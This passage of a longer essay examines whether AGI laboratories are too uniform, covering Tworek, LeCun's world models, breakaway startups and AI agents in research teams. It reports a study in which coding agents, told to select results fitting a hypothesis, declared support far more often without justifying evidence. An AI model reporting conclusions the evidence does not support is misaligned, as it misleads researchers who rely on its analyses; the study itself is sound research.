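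## Whether today's AGI laboratories are too uniform

A director can use such an agreement only if the laboratory employs people from rival schools, and some prominent researchers say that today's laboratories employ hardly any. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their main competitors all train transformers to predict text and other data, then refine them with reinforcement learning. The dispute is over whether they do this because it is the best route to AGI or because competition leaves them little choice.

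### The charge

Jerry Tworek helped build the approach he now criticises. He worked on GPT-4 and was in the core group behind o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He left OpenAI in January 2026 to try research he said was hard to do there.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises an interview in which the researcher said that all the major laboratories are refining the same technology, and that most users can't tell their best models apart. He blamed competition, which forces companies to keep showing strong models to hold their users and justify their spending on chips. He also thought that rigid organisation charts made it hard for teams to work together, and that very high pay made researchers unwilling to risk their jobs on an idea that might fail. If he is right,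 the laboratories would look alike even if a better method existed. Kitcher's model gives a similar result when two companies both pursue the favoured method, since neither gains by switching alone.

In 2024, Tworek thought large-scale reinforcement learning might produce AGI in 2025, according to *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He changed his mind after seeing models improve faster on tests than on vague, changing problems outside the laboratory, and now expects AGI by 2029. His change of mind makes his criticism more credible, although he is also raising money for a company based on that criticism.

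Yann LeCun rejects more of the approach. He told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, after 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs in Paris to build world models. As Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports, he argues that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In talks he has supported this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, which gives

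16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A language model trained on 30 trillion word fragments of 3 bytes each has processed about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, drawn from a large part of the internet. A child takes in slightly more data than that in four years through the eyes alone.

But bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, whereas people wrote the text partly to pass on what they had already worked out. People who are blind from birth also become generally intelligent, so vision cannot be essential, though they still learn from touch, sound and their own movements. The calculation is stronger evidence that text leaves out a great deal, and weaker evidence that a machine needs the missing information.

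In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a broader complaint about a "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck determine what researchers pursue. One of their examples is Sara Hooker's argument that deep learning revived in the 2010s largely because chips suited to it had become widely available. A method that needed different chips could have lost regardless of its merit. They want the field to divide its computing power more evenly among goals and approaches. They concede that some recent definitions of AGI avoid part of the trouble, but argue that a better definition would not be enough, because people usually adopt AGI as a goal when they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many.

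Dividing computing power evenly between approaches would be a large sacrifice for any one laboratory. Giving a tenth of it to another approach would delay the main project by only about eight weeks, according to the earlier estimate. The criticism that laboratories are too uniform is therefore stronger if the large ones give other approaches less than a tenth. They don't publish how they divide their computing power.

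### What the breakaway companies have produced

AMI raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Its researchers use a design called a joint embedding predictive architecture. One network turns each observation into a list of numbers, and another predicts how the list will change after a given action. Because the system predicts the list rather than every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. To plan, it predicts the results of several actions and chooses the action whose result is closest to its goal.

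So far the results are mostly research papers. Preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind the design but also showed that current models are brittle, Tech Times reports. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method, co-authored by LeCun, that lets a world model adjust while planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected. In October he and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model trained on suitable data had formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*. That counts against the belief that size matters most, but it does not show that the small model could do the larger one's work. In September an AMI executive said the company was still in a "research and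 building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, has released more. Its Marble platform creates three-dimensional scenes that people can explore, and in November 2026 the newsletter *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO* reported that the company had opened another system, Atlas, to developers. In an essay quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Li calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI. LeCun uses it to mean a system that predicts the consequences of its own actions, which is a different aim from generating scenes, so the two companies are testing different ideas.

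Tworek's company, Core Automation, wants models that keep learning after their release. Today's models can use new information during a conversation but lose it afterwards. Developers can retrain a model, but this takes a lot of data and may damage what the model already knew. Tworek and his co-founder Rohan Anil, who helped lead the main training of Google's Gemini models, hope to build a better way of learning into the design. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* adds that the company plans to automate much of its own research. It had no product as of May, according to Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk*, and by August it was seeking up to $500 million (Axios, 2026). Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, is considering replacing gradient descent altogether.

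None of these companies has shown a system that rivals the leading models across a wide range of tasks. Most are about a year old, and AMI's entire funding would pay for roughly one of the billion-dollar training runs that Epoch AI's researchers expected by 2027. Their lack of products is therefore weak evidence against their ideas.

The companies have made the field more varied but have created few mixed teams. Core Automation has hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic and puts specialists in network design, training methods and computer systems on one team, but nearly all of these people come from deep learning. Their former laboratories have lost some of the employees most likely to question the main approach.

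### Whether Google DeepMind is an exception

Google DeepMind is the strongest candidate for an exception among the large laboratories. It built AlphaGo with methods from three schools. This Week in Robotic Learning's *The General Purpose World Model Labs* lists it beside AMI and World Labs as a developer of world models. In 2024 its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems, which combined neural networks with formal logic, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

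A year later, however, a version of Gemini solved five of the six in ordinary language, without anyone translating the problems into logic first. In December 2026 DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof under a mathematician's guidance. The laboratory still explores several approaches, but its most general system belongs to the same family as its competitors'. DeepMind as an organisation is therefore best described as a partial exception. Nobody outside it knows how much computing power its other approaches receive, or whether their supporters have any say in the design of Gemini.

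### What the dominant approach has achieved

The large laboratories can reply that they all use this approach because it keeps working. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Under that hypothesis, any method for solving a basic kind of logic puzzle must take exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. Anthropic published its own refutation, and an internal Claude model had found the central idea without human input. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

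These results defeat the common argument that language models can only repeat patterns in past data. Models trained largely on human writing disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many computer scientists had built results. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, whom Singer and Garzino Demo discuss, made the argument in 2024, claiming that an AI trained on what people knew in the late nineteenth century would have concluded that powered flight was impossible. A system from a single school can evidently overturn an assumption that a whole field has relied on, at least where a proof can settle the matter.

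The proof of that refutation was written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Checking explicit statements by fixed rules is a method from the symbolic tradition. So the laboratories benefit from a rival school's tools without employing many of its members, much as the builders of Harpy used Dragon after its inventor had left.

Progress on practical work has also been fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling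 about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, in about 22 months.

In a survey of 475 AI researchers for AAAI's panel, published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, Eryk Salvaggio reports in Tech Policy Press. The best models could handle hour-long tasks at the time, and some respondents might answer differently now. They may also have disagreed about what counted as a current approach, since large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning was only months old. Surveying laboratory staff would not have given a neutral answer either. Salvaggio points out that few people train for a career building something they think impossible or undesirable.

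### What the record leaves open

How much the recent successes should change someone's mind depends on why they doubted the approach. Suppose two sceptics each gave it a 25% chance of being sufficient for AGI, or odds of 1 to 3. Both thought that if it was sufficient, AI had a 30% chance of proving a result as hard as the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. The first put the chance at only 5% if the approach was insufficient. By Bayes' rule, the proof multiplies this sceptic's odds by 0.30/0.05, or 6, which raises the 25% to 67%. The second expected even an insufficient approach to do well at mathematics, and put the chance at 25%. The proof multiplies this sceptic's odds by only 1.2, which raises the 25% to 29%.

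Tworek is closer to the second sceptic. He agrees that reinforcement learning makes models much better at tasks researchers have defined, but complains that the models stop learning once they leave the laboratory. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, though METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. A person who spends a year on a project learns a great deal about it. If Tworek is right, the trend in time horizons should slow before it reaches year-long tasks, unless developers find a substitute for this learning, such as good written notes. His prediction can be tested within a few years, whatever happens to his company.

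Better performance does not make it safer for the laboratories to assume that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use, and it makes a mistake more serious, especially if the harm is irreversible. Tworek's plan would make that assumption even weaker, because a model that keeps learning from its users may soon differ from the one that passed the tests.

By contrast, VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes LeCun as saying that one can give his world models goals and that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". This is a useful challenge to developers of language models, who have to train good behaviour into a system and then hope that it lasts. But a system that does only what its goal requires can still cause harm if the goal leaves out something people care about, or if its predictions are wrong.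 Supporters of each approach have noticed a real weakness in the other, as the argument for rival schools would predict, but they have done so from different companies.

### Outsiders in alignment research

Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have often asked for colleagues with other backgrounds. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, pointed out that a system trained on people's answers depends on how well those people reason and how honestly they reply. They suggested testing some alignment methods with people in every role before machines were good enough to take part. For example, two people could debate a question in front of a third, to see whether the honest side tends to win.

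Refine was one of two programmes that tried to bring in new people. Adam Shimi ran it in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. It supported a small group for about three months while they developed new approaches of their own instead of joining existing projects. Shimi wrote afterwards that it had not produced the radically different research agendas he wanted, and that Conjecture planned no second round.

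PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, began the same year with a summer fellowship that paired researchers from fields such as biology, neuroscience and economics with mentors in alignment. It later supported work by the neuroscientist Adam Shai and his colleagues, who used a theory from physics about how an ideal observer should revise its beliefs about a hidden process. Those beliefs can form an intricate fractal when plotted as points. In 2024 the researchers trained a small transformer on data from such a process and found the same shape in its internal activity. This is a good example of what expertise diversity can add without anyone on the team having to reject neural networks.

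Outsiders are hard to recruit. Organisers mostly reach people who already read about alignment. Salvaggio's point also applies, because someone who thinks AGI is impossible is unlikely to apply for a fellowship on controlling it. Established scientists with strong rival views usually have jobs they are reluctant to leave for three months, so short programmes tend to attract people early in their careers, who are less attached to any school of thought. Newcomers also need time to learn which ideas have already failed, and they may absorb the field's assumptions as they learn, both of which happen faster with a mentor.

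Even outsiders who join may have little influence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that research groups sometimes ask experts from less respected disciplines only for narrow advice and exclude them from design decisions. Recruiting sceptics for one well-defined task seems easier. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk put in many hours without having to adopt the other side's view or change careers.

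### Research teams that include AI agents

AI agents now do part of the work of building AI. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If agents take over more of this work, a team's variety will depend partly on how much the agents differ.

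Singer and Garzino Demo argue that AI agents should differ a great deal. Variety causes misunderstandings and personal friction in human teams, but agents largely avoid these problems, and many agents can explore in parallel. They describe three ways to make agents differ. The easiest is to make one model's choices more random by raising its temperature. At temperature *T*, each option's probability becomes proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/*T*. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. If one of the two options started at 1 in 10,000, it would rise to about 1 in 100. A higher temperature helps an agent try something unusual, but it also makes bad options more likely.

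Another way is to give copies of a model different roles, such as economist and political theorist. Agents differ most deeply when they have different training data or designs, as a transformer and a neuro-symbolic system do, because they are then less likely to make the same mistakes. Singer and Garzino Demo also want some groups of agents to work separately, since a cautious agent in charge of all the others might reject a strange idea before any of them had developed it. Their case relies heavily on models of human groups, so direct evidence about agents is valuable.

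Seventy-three teams of researchers once used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI CODING AGENTS IN SOCIAL SCIENCE*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each, and compared their work with that of 20 of the human teams. They described every statistical analysis by 174 yes-or-no choices. The similarity of two analyses is the number of "yes" choices they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If each has 20 "yes" choices and they share 12, the similarity is 12/28, or 0.43.

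| Analyses compared | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Human teams with one another | about 0.45 |
| Claude Code with itself | about 0.45 |
| Codex with itself | 0.70 |
| Claude Code with Codex | 0.55 |
| Humans with Codex | 0.45 |
| Humans with Claude Code | 0.38 |

Repeated runs of Claude Code varied about as much as the human teams did, and produced 1,058 analyses to the humans' 342. Claude Code's main analyses usually included both the number of immigrants in a country and the rate of new arrivals, which none of the human analyses did. So the agents did not simply make research more alike. Their estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

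The two agents did resemble each other more than either resembled the human teams, although different companies had built them. Both used a narrower range of countries than the human teams, and both departed from human practice in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into one scale. This slightly supports Tworek's complaint, since models from rival laboratories may have similar blind spots.

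Agents may also narrow the choice of topics. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, asked a small Claude model to suggest one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and paper titles. Four of the 24 received near-duplicates, all about measuring uncertainty in medical images. This is only mild evidence of a problem, because researchers in the same speciality often choose similar topics without AI. In a larger test with 95 researchers, the group reduced the overlap by using more detailed profiles and penalising suggestions that resembled earlier ones. The ideas still suited each person almost as well.

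### Whether copies of one model can disagree usefully

A laboratory could ask one copy of its model to argue for symbolic AI and another to criticise the design. The first copy could probably cover the rival school's literature better than most connectionists, and it would have no career to protect. But both copies would be assigned critics, and Nemeth and colleagues found assigned critics less stimulating than sincere ones. Nobody knows whether people would react to an AI critic in the same way.

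Alizadeh and colleagues found a related difficulty: giving an agent a belief did not make it an effective advocate. When they told the agents to think of themselves as researchers who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, the agents chose different methods but reached much the same estimates and conclusions. They then told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but its runs declaring support for the hypothesis rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20. Codex's rose only from 3 to 5.

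A director who asks an agent to show that a design works may thus get agreement the evidence does not justify, and asking for objections may produce equally unreliable criticism. Twelve of Claude Code's 20 plans under this instruction contained no rule for interpreting the results, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. Kahneman recommended that human opponents write down in advance how they would interpret each result, and this may be just as useful for agents.

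Copies of a model also share the gaps in its training. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that a model criticising its own answer draws on the same knowledge that produced the mistake. Suppose each reviewer has a 0.6 chance of detecting a flaw. Three independent reviewers would all miss it with probability 0.4³, or about 0.06. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model that cannot detect 30% of flaws and detects each of the others with probability 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Each copy still has a 0.6 chance of detecting a flaw overall, but all three would miss it with probability of about 0.30, even if they err independently on the flaws they can detect.

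| Number of reviewers | Independent reviewers find the flaw | Copies of one model find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 10 | more than 0.99 | 0.70 |

Adding more copies after the first few is almost useless, but a single reviewer with different blind spots could find some of the remaining 30%. These figures are invented. Human colleagues from the same school also share some blind spots. Copies should be good at finding slips in code or arithmetic, which a model may make in one run and avoid in the next. They are least reliable at catching assumptions built into their training, such as the belief that text contains most of what an intelligent system needs to know.

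Using models from several companies would help somewhat, but the similarity between Claude Code and Codex suggests this would not be enough. An agent with a different design would be a better critic, but the most capable agents all come from the dominant approach. Until a company such as AMI builds a system that can follow and criticise the design of a frontier model, a laboratory that wants such dissent will have to get it from people.
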